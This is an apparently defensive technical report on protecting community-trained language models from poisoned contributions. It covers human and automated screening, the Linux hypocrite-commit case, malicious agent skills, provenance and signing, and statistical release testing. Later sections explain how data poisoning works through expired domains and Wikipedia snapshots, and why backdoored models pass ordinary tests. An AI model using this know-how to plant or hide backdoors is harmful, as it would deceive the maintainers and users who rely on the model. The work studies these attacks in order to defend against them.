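No study appears to have tested whether people can spot poisoned examples in instruction-tuning data. Draganov and colleagues write that their poisoned examples looked harmless to them, but they did not formally test this with human reviewers.

The closest experiment concerns short texts for training classifiers. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) mixed 40 poisoned texts with 160 clean ones and asked three people whether each was machine-generated or human-written. The score for their answers, macro F1, combines missed cases and false alarms and weights the two categories equally. Tossing a coin would score about 45 out of 100 on this mixture.

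| Kind of poison | Film reviews | Social media posts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word inserted | 81.2 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Sentence rewritten in a fixed structure | 65.3 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| Synonyms substituted, label still correct | 56.7 | 50.9 | 68.3 |

People did well when the poisoned text looked strange, but little better than chance on two of the three sets when it read naturally. Their task was to identify machine-generated text rather than poison, so reviewers who knew what to look for might have done better. Checking for machine-generated text would also work poorly on contributions today, because honest contributors use language models too.

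In a test described in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had learned the typical signs of a backdoor did no better than chance at finding the one poisoned image among five. The attack was designed to be invisible, and images can hide changes that text can't, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would spot a poisoned written question and answer.

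*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd) says that people can easily filter out ungrammatical or unnatural text, which agrees with the first row of the table. Human readers also have knowledge that a filter may lack. If a fluent answer about a medicine gave a dangerous dose, a pharmacist would probably notice it, but a reviewer with no medical training probably wouldn't. A reviewer who knows the subject may therefore catch more false claims in well-written text than a second general reviewer would.

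### The flawed Linux patches

In the best-known test of human reviewers, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in August 2020. They used false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. They called the patches "hypocrite commits" and described the project in a paper published in February 2021.

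The dispute became public that April because a separate university project on finding bugs had led to more doubtful patches, as Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* explains. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, asked developers to stop accepting patches from the university and to review its earlier ones.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then had to re-examine 435 contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the board found none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel.

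This result is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection rate. A patch can fail because a reviewer recognises the flaw, a reviewer objects to something else, or nobody replies. Linux reviewers also specialise in the part of the kernel they look after, while a volunteer who reviews skills on every subject can't be a specialist in all of them.

The researchers had a reason for secrecy, since reviewers read more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested. But the developers had not agreed to take part, they lost time, and a mistake could have put a real flaw into software that runs much of the internet. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). It also reported an email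 account that the board had missed, which a visiting student had used to send four patches. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* lists the board's recommendations, which included an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practices.

A project building a community model could run such a test fairly. Its reviewers could agree in advance to receive some fake submissions, without knowing which ones, and a coordinator could remove the fakes before training. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 fakes, their true detection rate for that kind of flaw would probably be between 67% and 89%. No one has published an estimate this informative about human review of instruction data.

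### Malicious skills for AI agents

Marketplaces for agent skills offer more recent evidence on automatic screening. An agent skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent reads when it does a certain kind of task. Skills are not training data, so they don't change the model's parameters, and they affect only people whose agents use them. A malicious skill may contain instructions to steal passwords or install malware.

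*MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven public registries. The scanner flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, or about 0.27% of all the skills scanned. Of those 400, 262 came from three registries that said they already ran security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers 134,934 skills from three public marketplaces and reports 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind a useful function. The two collections may overlap, and both counts are minimums because nobody read the skills that the scanners passed.

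Scanners often disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 19.29%, or about 5,200, but all five agreed on only 33. If the true share of malicious skills is close to the 0.27% in the *MalSkills* scan, nearly all of the 5,200 were false alarms.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as dangerous. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a comparison by Koc and others, who point out that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it gives an agent too much authority. Maintainers of a shared model face a similar problem with training examples that look harmless but weaken the model's refusals.

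*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on roughly 4,000 malicious skills and as many harmless ones. Snyk Agent Scan caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. SkillScan-Security caught 84.0% but wrongly flagged about 63%. A registry with mostly honest contributors could hardly use SkillScan-Security to block submissions, because it would reject most of the harmless ones.

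The benchmark also includes 703 malicious skills found in a public registry, and 607 of them contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The harmful software was outside the file that a reviewer would read. A scanner has to follow the link to find it, as with the linked documents that InstructLab's content scan skipped.

### How many flags are real

Even a good check produces mostly false flags when bad submissions are rare. In one registry covered by *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), 814 of 25,187 skills looked suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 21 of those as malicious, or about one in 39.

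Suppose a project receives 1,000 submissions and 5 are malicious. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag, on average,

5 × 0.90 + 995 × 0.05 = 4.5 + 49.75 ≈ 54

submissions, of which 4 or 5 are really malicious. A reviewer who opens a flagged submission will therefore find an honest one more than nine times out of ten. Rejecting every flagged submission would turn away about 50 honest people.

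If the check's errors are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.90⁵) of catching all five and a 41% chance of missing at least one. The table shows how this changes with two checks of the same quality, and with the error rates that Furukawa and Oprea found for poison that looks correct. Their rates apply to single examples, so using them for whole submissions is only an illustration.

| Screening | Flags per 1,000 | Really malicious | Chance that at least one of the five passes |
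|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 54 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Two checks, either can flag | 102 | 5.0 | 5% |
| Two checks, both must flag | 7 | 4.1 | 65% |
| Best outlier filter, correct-looking poison | 15 | 1.9 | 99% |
| AI judge, correct-looking poison | 46 | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

Letting either check raise a flag makes the project much safer and roughly doubles the work. A team that can do 30 reviews a week would need between three and four weeks to review 102 flagged submissions. Reading all 1,000 submissions closely would take 33 weeks, but reviewing only the flagged ones leaves nearly 900 without a close reading.

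The 5% also holds only if the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both look at the same text in the same way. A poisoned submission that gets past one language model will probably get past another. Asking five judges and counting votes has the same weakness. A second check adds more if it uses different evidence. For example, one check could grade the answers in a submission while another counts how often the same request appears across all submissions.

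## Recording where each contribution came from

Some bad contributions will pass every check, so a maintainer needs to be able to return to any contribution months later and find out what it affected. A provenance record makes this possible if it includes who submitted the contribution, which version of which source it used, what licence covers it, who approved it, which training examples the teacher model generated from it, and which versions of the shared model trained on those examples. InstructLab's files recorded the submitter, source version and licence fairly well, and GitHub's pull request history recorded the approver. The training examples and model versions are harder to trace, because the link to the source can easily be lost once the teacher model starts generating examples.

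### InstructLab's attribution files

Contributors to InstructLab had to submit a short attribution file with the title of their source, a link to it, its licence and its creators. According to the guide, the link should go to a specific revision where possible. The file for the black-capped chickadee gives the revision number of the Wikipedia article, so a reader can still open the text the contributor used. The file for the inclusive-language skill lists three Wikipedia articles without specifying revisions, so the text may have changed since.

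The contributor who wrote the examples for the synonyms skill released them under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which forbids commercial use. InstructLab required third-party material to have a licence that allowed commercial use, and its list of example licences didn't include this one. The rule didn't explicitly cover a contributor's own writing, but the licence would still be a problem for a company that wanted to sell a product based on the model. InstructLab's automatic check didn't cover the licence, although a program could have compared it with the list in a fraction of a second.

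The reasoning files credited to IBM have no attribution files, and that includes the one with the wrong answers about sales and fruit. A maintainer who wanted to check the same author's other work would have only the word "IBM" to start from and would have to search the repository's history.

### What a sign-off certifies

The sign-off that InstructLab required is a line with the contributor's name and email address. Under the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the contributor uses this line to certify that they either created the work and have the right to submit it, adapted earlier work under a suitable open licence, or received the work unchanged from someone who made the same certification. Linux developers introduced this procedure to document the chain of people who had submitted each change, after a company called SCO Group claimed that the kernel contained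 its code without permission.

The certificate is neither a contract nor a licence, and contributors don't have to specify which of the three cases applies. This is inconvenient for training data, because a maintainer needs to know whether a contributor wrote an answer, copied it or generated it with a model. A project could ask about this on its submission form, but the answer, like the sign-off, would depend on the contributor's honesty. Software can confirm that the sign-off line is present and correctly formatted, but not that the name is real.

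Contributors also agree that the project may keep the record, including their personal information, indefinitely. Someone who contributes knowledge about their own illness, for example, may not want that. The project could let these contributors use a pseudonym in public.

### Sources that change after selection

A link alone doesn't reliably identify a source, because the content behind it can change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the dataset's creators looked at them. By then, some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. The paper estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

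They bought a few of these domains and served no images from them, to see whether people still downloaded the datasets. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of a dataset by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

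Their second attack concerns Wikipedia, which regularly publishes downloadable snapshots of its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from past snapshot times and the speed of corrections that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate ignores limits on how fast one person can edit and the possibility of a ban, so it is more a measure of the weakness than a forecast. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they analysed, which matters to a project that hopes to improve a model in smaller languages.

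Pinning a source, which means recording its exact version, protects against the first attack. InstructLab pinned each knowledge document to a commit, a saved state of a repository with its own identifier. A commit is safer than a version label such as "v2" because the owner of a repository can move a label to different content. In March 2025, attackers moved the labels of changed-files, a tool that thousands of GitHub projects used in their automatic checks. Projects that had pinned the tool to a commit kept the original code. The final version of InstructLab's format check used the same tool and pinned it to a commit.

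Pinning a source keeps its text from changing, but the text may still be wrong. For example, a contributor can pin a Wikipedia revision that somebody vandalised a minute earlier. A project could reduce this risk by accepting only revisions that stood for at least a day. When editors corrected a bad edit in Carlini and colleagues' data, they did so within five minutes 50% of the time and within a day about 90% of the time. But this wouldn't help much with subtle errors or articles that few people read. A pinned source also misses later corrections, so a project should compare its sources with their current versions from time to time.

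A pin doesn't preserve the text either. Both of InstructLab's surviving knowledge entries refer to documents in the same personal repository, although the entries credit different people. If the owner deleted that repository, the commit identifier would still identify the exact text that was missing but couldn't restore it. The project should therefore keep its own copy of every source whose licence allows it.

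### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different result. If h is the hash that a project recorded when it accepted a document x, anyone can later test a copy x′ by checking whether

SHA-256(x′) = h

Commit identifiers are hashes too, but most repositories, including InstructLab's, use an older method, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, has since added protection against that attack, but a contributor who controls the source repository is best placed to attempt a new one. Recording each document's SHA-256 hash as well takes almost no extra effort.

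Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 image dataset with the images at the same web addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash but barely changes how the image looks. A project that discarded every mismatch would lose 62% of the images still online. A community model project that keeps its own copies of short texts avoids this problem.

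### Signatures

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to someone's identity. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Secret keys can leak, so Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing system, instead lets signers log in with an existing account and gives them a certificate that expires soon afterwards. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, the system hashes the content and signs the short result, which makes the method practical for large datasets and models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that whoever verifies a signature must specify both the expected account and the service that vouches for it. A valid signature from an unexpected account should therefore fail the check.

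A model usually consists of several files, and someone could swap one while leaving the others intact. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) addresses this by listing the hash of every file and signing the whole list. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) write in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the list can include datasets as well as weights. A community project could therefore sign a model together with its training data. When they wrote, a standard way to include information about where the training data came from was still only planned.

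NVIDIA has used the format to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind the format, says the format has also been integrated into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The signing software had reached version 1.1.1 by December 2025, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

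These signatures let users confirm that they have the files the publisher signed, but not that those files came out of the intended training process. OpenSSF acknowledges this gap for models on public hubs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It also recommends a second signature at publication. For a project like InstructLab, the machine that trains the model should sign it as soon as training ends, before anyone copies it elsewhere.

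### Statements about how a model was built

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim, or attestation. An integrity claim gives a file's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the file. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Each claim identifies who made it, so that users can decide whom to trust.

A maintainer needs provenance claims to connect a model with its contributions. Two tools from ordinary software help with these claims. in-toto provides a standard format for attaching a signed statement to a file's hash, and OMS uses that format for its list of files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a statement about a build should contain and how hard it should be to forge. At SLSA's higher levels, the build service creates and signs the statement, so the person who started the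 build can't easily change it.

A person loaded the data onto InstructLab's build machine by hand, so anyone with full control of that machine could also have written a false statement about the data. A separate service that fetched the accepted files, hashed them and started the training would reduce this risk.

With some programs, an outsider can repeat the build and confirm that the result is identical. Model developers usually can't offer this check, because training a large model twice on the same data generally produces slightly different parameters. The processors may add numbers in a different order, and the hashes then differ even if everyone was honest. Users therefore have to rely on the build service's statement more than they would with such a program.

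### Describing the data

Several formats describe what a dataset contains. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, records a dataset's files, structure, licence and creators in a form that programs can read. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing software components and have since added fields for datasets and models. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for recording a dataset's source, history and permitted uses.

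| Tool | What it records | Version | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | Which files an identity signed | Software 1.1.1, 2025 | NVIDIA's own models in NGC; Kaggle |
| SLSA | Who built a file, how and from what | 1.2, 2025 | Packages on npm |
| Croissant | A dataset's files, structure and licence | 1.0, March 2024 | Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML |
| SPDX dataset profile | A dataset's origin, collection and licence | 3.0, April 2024 | An earlier SPDX version is an international standard for software |
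| CycloneDX | The software, models and data in a product | 1.7, October 2025 | Mainly software inventories |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, history and permitted uses | 1.0, 2024 | Member companies helped write and test them |

None of these formats checks whether its contents are correct. They are also designed mainly for whole datasets, but a maintainer needs to trace individual contributions. A small project could keep one plain text file per contribution and produce a Croissant description when it publishes the combined dataset. It could use the other formats if a company that depended on the model asked for them.

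### How often licences are missing

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences those sites did list were wrong. By tracing the datasets back to their creators, the researchers reduced the share without a licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information already existed, but nobody had copied it to the hosting sites.

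A newer audit suggests that documentation is still poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked for licence files, which contain the full terms, in 3,338 datasets and 6,664 models. They were missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 93.4% of the models, but from only 39.8% of the 28,516 applications in the study. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because a dataset can display the name of a licence without including its text. Leaving out the text still matters, because common licences such as Apache 2.0 require people who pass on a work to include a copy of the licence.

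The same audit found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face listed any training dataset. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), another licence audit, reports that the listed dataset names were often incomplete, for example because they lacked the organisation's name. The researchers had to search for the full names before they could link models to their data. A project can avoid this problem by giving every contribution a permanent number and never reusing it.

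### The European Union's training-data summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including free and open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

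Providers use the Commission's template to report their main public datasets, their use of licensed and other private data, the web domains they used most, and their use of user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, most providers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them, while smaller companies have a lower requirement. Providers don't have to list individual works, so they could comply fully without being able to trace any contribution.

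A project that only fine-tunes an existing model may not have to publish a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. LAB's 1.2 million examples would come to 600 million tokens if they averaged 500 tokens each, and ten passes over them would be less than 1% of a pretraining run on a trillion tokens. The company that trained the original model would still have to publish a summary for it. Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to summarize only the data used in the modification.

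### A complete record for one contribution

The following record is for an invented piece of knowledge about storing seed potatoes. The people, the publisher and the shortened hashes are invented too.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contribution | K-0412, received 3 March 2026 |
| Submitted by | Account fieldnotes27; email address confirmed, real name not checked |
| Source | *Storing Seed Potatoes*, third edition, Northmoor Growers' Association; downloaded 1 March |
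| Exact source text | The project's saved copy, hash 9c41e7… |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0, from a notice on page 2 of the saved copy |
| Changes to the source | The contributor converted it to plain text and removed two tables; new hash 52ab08… |
| Seed examples | 15 questions and answers, hash d07f3b…; the contributor reports writing them without AI |
| Checks | Format, duplicates and personal data: no problems. Facts: one flag, which the contributor corrected |
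| Approval | Triager mossgate, 12 March; approver redkite, 19 March; both for hashes 52ab08… and d07f3b… |
| Synthetic data | Batch G-0412-1, 24 March; name and hash of the teacher model; version of its instructions; 640 pairs written, 118 discarded, 522 kept |
| Model versions | 2.3, released 20 April, trained on all 522 pairs; 2.4, released 18 May, replayed 130 of them |
| Later events | 2 June: the association corrected a storage temperature in section 4 |

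Projects are most likely to lose the entry for synthetic data. According to InstructLab's *Taxonomy trees*, the process required only the file of questions and answers. The attribution file was an addition for the shared taxonomy. A tool that followed these requirements could generate thousands of examples without reading where their source came from.

To keep the link, the program that runs the teacher should label each example as soon as it is written. In the invented record, the label for one pair might be "K-0412, batch G-0412-1, pair 317, section 4". When the association corrects its guide in June, the maintainer can search for every pair that came from section 4. If there are 37, the maintainer can replace those and keep the other 485. Without the labels, someone would have to search the training data for statements about potatoes and temperature, and could easily miss a paraphrase.

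LAB makes this labelling fairly easy because its teacher works on one leaf of the taxonomy at a time. If several contributions share a leaf, the label has to list every one whose seed examples the teacher saw.

Labels take up little space. At 100 bytes each, labels for 1.2 million examples would need about 120 megabytes, compared with roughly 14 gigabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. Preserving the labels through every later step is harder. If a program removes duplicates, it should add the labels of the discarded copies to the copy it keeps. If another model rewrites an example, the new version should keep the old label and add that model's name. The training program usually needs only the text, so the labels can stay in a separate file as long as each one includes the hash of its example.

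The record becomes much less precise if the project uses its own model as the teacher. If version 2.3 writes examples for a later retraining round, any contribution it was trained on might have influenced them, but the label can only identify version 2.3 as a whole. A project that wants to trace its data closely has a good reason to use an outside teacher or an early version of its own model that was trained on no contributions.

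### What a record cannot show

A contribution can have a complete record and still be false. If the potato guide gave a dangerous temperature, its hashes would still match, its signatures would be valid and its licence would be in order. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signers may make false claims, and expects users to trust those signers less once they find out. This can discourage people who care about their reputation, but only after somebody discovers the false claim.

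The record also can't show intent. An attacker and a careless gardener could submit the same wrong temperature from the same source. A maintainer might become suspicious if several new accounts submitted material from one obscure website on the same day, but a school class could produce the same pattern. The sender's intent doesn't affect the immediate decision about whether to remove the material.

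A signature also cannot identify the person behind an account. It shows that someone had access to the account or key at the time, but that person may have stolen it, as with the npm credentials. One person can also open several accounts and approve or praise their own work. Checking passports would reduce this problem, but it would deter many honest volunteers and leave the project with sensitive documents to protect. A reasonable compromise is to record how the project checked each identity, as in the entry for fieldnotes27, and to require stronger proof only from the people who can approve contributions or start a build.

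## Testing contributions in a trial model before release

A provenance record shows which contributions went into a model, but not how they changed its behaviour. Maintainers can find that out before release by training a candidate build and testing it.

1. They write down the tests and the limits for each result before training starts.
2. They train the candidate on the data behind the last release plus a batch of new contributions.
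3. They run the same tests on the candidate and the last release. The tests cover general ability, safety and the tasks that the contributors wanted to improve.
4. They release the candidate if it stays within every limit. Otherwise they reject the batch, or split it and test the parts.

The limits have to come first because people who have spent weeks on a build can easily find reasons to excuse a bad result.

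### What to compare

InstructLab evaluated its models in two stages. Training produced several snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and the software picked the one with the best results. It then ran its full set of tests, which did not cover refusals, on that checkpoint. A project that copies this process should use different questions in each stage, because luck partly determines which checkpoint scores best on any one test.

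Red Hat's *Evaluating the model* includes a sample report from this software. The average skill score rises from 5.78 to 6.00 out of 10, and nine skills improve. But mathematical reasoning falls from 7.33 to 6.00, and reasoning about time falls from 5.67 to 4.67. A project that set a limit only on the average would accept this model, so it also needs limits for the skills that matter most to it.

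Scores for single skills can be very noisy, though. In the same report, the score for listing synonyms rose from 4.50 to 4.67. If the test had one question for each of that skill's six seed examples, the total rose from 27 points to 28, which means one answer got one extra point.

The table shows limits that an invented project might set.

| Area | Test | Limit for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2,000 general questions | Score at most 3 points below the last release |
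| Safety | 1,140 harmful requests | At most 38 harmful answers, if the last release gave 23 |
| Needless refusals | 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusal rate at most 3 points higher |
| Contributed tasks | New questions written by reviewers | Average score at least 5 points higher |

If a project compares each candidate only with the last release, its model could become slightly less safe every time without exceeding a limit. The project should therefore also set a fixed limit on harmful answers.

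### One at a time or in batches

Testing each contribution in its own build shows the effect of that contribution most clearly, but 64 contributions then need 64 builds. Software projects face the same problem with automated tests. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) gives the example of 50 changes that all need the same tests. Testing them together saves 49 of the 50 runs if they pass.

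The saving depends on how often batches pass. If each contribution has a 1% chance of being harmful, 53% of batches of 64 will contain no harmful ones. At 5%, only 4% will, so smaller batches make more sense.

When a batch fails, the maintainers can first reread the contributions, which takes much less work than another build. If nothing stands out, they can search by halving. Suppose exactly one of the 64 contributions is faulty. The maintainers train a build with 32 of them. The faulty one is among those 32 if the build fails and among the other 32 if it passes. They then test 16 of the remaining candidates, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, so they find the faulty contribution in six builds. Testing the contributions one at a time could take up to 64. One more build, with the other 63 contributions, should confirm the result.

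The six builds have to run one after another because each depends on the result of the one before. If a build and its tests take a week, the search takes six weeks. A project with enough machines could run 64 single builds at once and finish in a week, but few volunteer projects have that many machines.

Halving can fail when two contributions do harm only in combination, as when each might contain too few poisoned examples to create a backdoor alone. A random split puts the two in different halves 51% of the time. The first half then passes, so the search moves to the second half, where every build also passes. The search then flags the last contribution left, which 31 times out of 32 is not one of the harmful pair.

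Testing both halves avoids this mistake. If both pass, the maintainers can keep the first half in every build and search the second half for the contribution that makes the build fail. They then keep that contribution and search the first half for its partner. With 64 contributions, this takes 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 builds.

Another option is to leave out one contribution at a time and train on the other 63. Removing either member of a harmful pair makes the problem disappear, so this method finds both. But if two contributions are each harmful alone, removing one leaves the other in place and every build still fails.

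| Method | Builds for 64 | One harmful contribution | Two harmful only together | Two harmful separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each alone | Up to 64 | Finds it | Finds neither | Finds both |
| Simple halving | 6 | Finds it | Often blames an innocent one | Finds one, then needs another search |
| Leave one out | Up to 64 | Finds it | Finds both | Finds neither |

It may also be that no single contribution caused the damage. Experiments by He, Xia and Henderson suggest that ordinary examples can each weaken refusals slightly. If that happens, both halves will show part of the damage, and the project has to change the whole mixture, for instance by taking fewer contributions or replaying more safety examples.

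### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose the last release gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and the candidate to 4%. The rate has doubled, but on 100 prompts the expected difference is only two answers, which could easily be luck. The usual formula for the number of prompts each model needs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally safe, counting errors in both directions. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size. The result is

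n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

prompts per model. On average, the last release would then give about 23 harmful answers and the candidate about 46. If the last release gives exactly 23, the difference becomes statistically significant when the candidate reaches 39, which is where the limit in the invented project comes from.

| Rate in the last release | Rate in the candidate | Prompts per model |
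|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |

Even with 1,140 prompts, the project would miss one real doubling in five. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, so 1,140 variations on 50 requests would reveal much less. Running many separate tests makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

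Many published safety tests are smaller than this. SORRY-Bench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 440 in its basic version. With the same power, it could distinguish a 2% rate only from rates of about 5.6% or more. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) used ten prompts in one test and warns that a refusal rate of 50% could then reflect a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. In *CANARY* (2026), a test of models' answers to 30 prompts first detected harmful medical advice in the training data when it made up 7.5% of the data. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time has a more than 50% chance of giving none in 30 prompts.

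### The same data can produce different models

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Changing only the seed can greatly change a model's safety. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset with different seeds, complied with 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2% of harmful requests. Three copies trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each complied with 0.3%, so how much safety varies between seeds depends on the data.

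In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem in smaller models. In their most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Results also varied when they repeated the test on a single model, because models usually generate text with some randomness.

Ability scores also vary with the training seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks trying to explain why their accuracy had not improved. They built five more training datasets. They then retrained one model with three seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect they had been trying to interpret was smaller than this 7.7-point spread.

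They also calculated how many builds they would have needed on each side of a comparison:

n ≥ 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, Δ is the difference to detect, and 1.28 corresponds to 90% power. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, required about 11 builds per side, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points required about 40. They could not run that many in either case. Harmful compliance has a standard deviation of about 12 points across the three Alpaca models, so detecting a 10-point change would take roughly 32 builds per side. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but 32 builds per side is clearly more than most projects could run.

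Deciding whether to release a model is easier than deciding which contribution damaged it. For a release, the maintainers need to know how one set of weights behaves, so they can train once and test the model with many prompts. They should then release exactly those weights, because retraining on the same data would produce a model that nobody has tested. To blame a contribution, they need to know whether it would cause harm across training runs, which requires training with several seeds.

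Using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison may help. The Alpaca models differed from models trained on another instruction dataset, Dolly, by only 1.4, 0.4 and 3.1 points when the seeds matched. But the pattern did not hold for a dataset of programming tasks, so a project can't rely on it.

Noise is especially harmful to a halving search because one wrong result misdirects every later build. If each of the six results has a 90% chance of being right, the search has a 53% chance of being right. Software developers face the same problem with tests that pass and fail at random, and *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) mentions a search method that one group designed because ordinary halving fails on such tests.

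### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

More prompts and more seeds do little against a backdoor, because ordinary test prompts don't contain the trigger.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) compared backdoored agents, which issue a harmful hidden command under a certain condition, with clean models trained by the same method. Four tests of safety, bias and factual accuracy could not separate the two groups. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger backdoored model and its clean counterpart scored within 0.3 points of each other.

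In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models' average scores on four ability tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean models. TruthfulQA scores shifted by up to 10% for some kinds of backdoor, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. *SilentCall* doesn't support this, and in the Greek experiment, changing only the seed moved a score by nearly as much. An unusual TruthfulQA score is worth investigating, but a model with a normal score may still have a backdoor.

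### Searching for the trigger

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, compared two main strategies over several years. One searches for a trigger, an input that sets off the bad behaviour, and the other looks for anomalies in the model's parameters. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger search arguably the more successful, especially as models grew. Analysing parameters was faster but worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

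Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and a scanner from Microsoft uses this to narrow the search for triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often included poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, scores them by how strongly they disturb the model's internal workings and its answers, and tries the ten best on ordinary questions.

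The backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also flag none of them about once in 18 attempts. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but its last step used different scores for fixed responses and insecure code, so a maintainer would need a suitable score for any other behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other types of backdoor.

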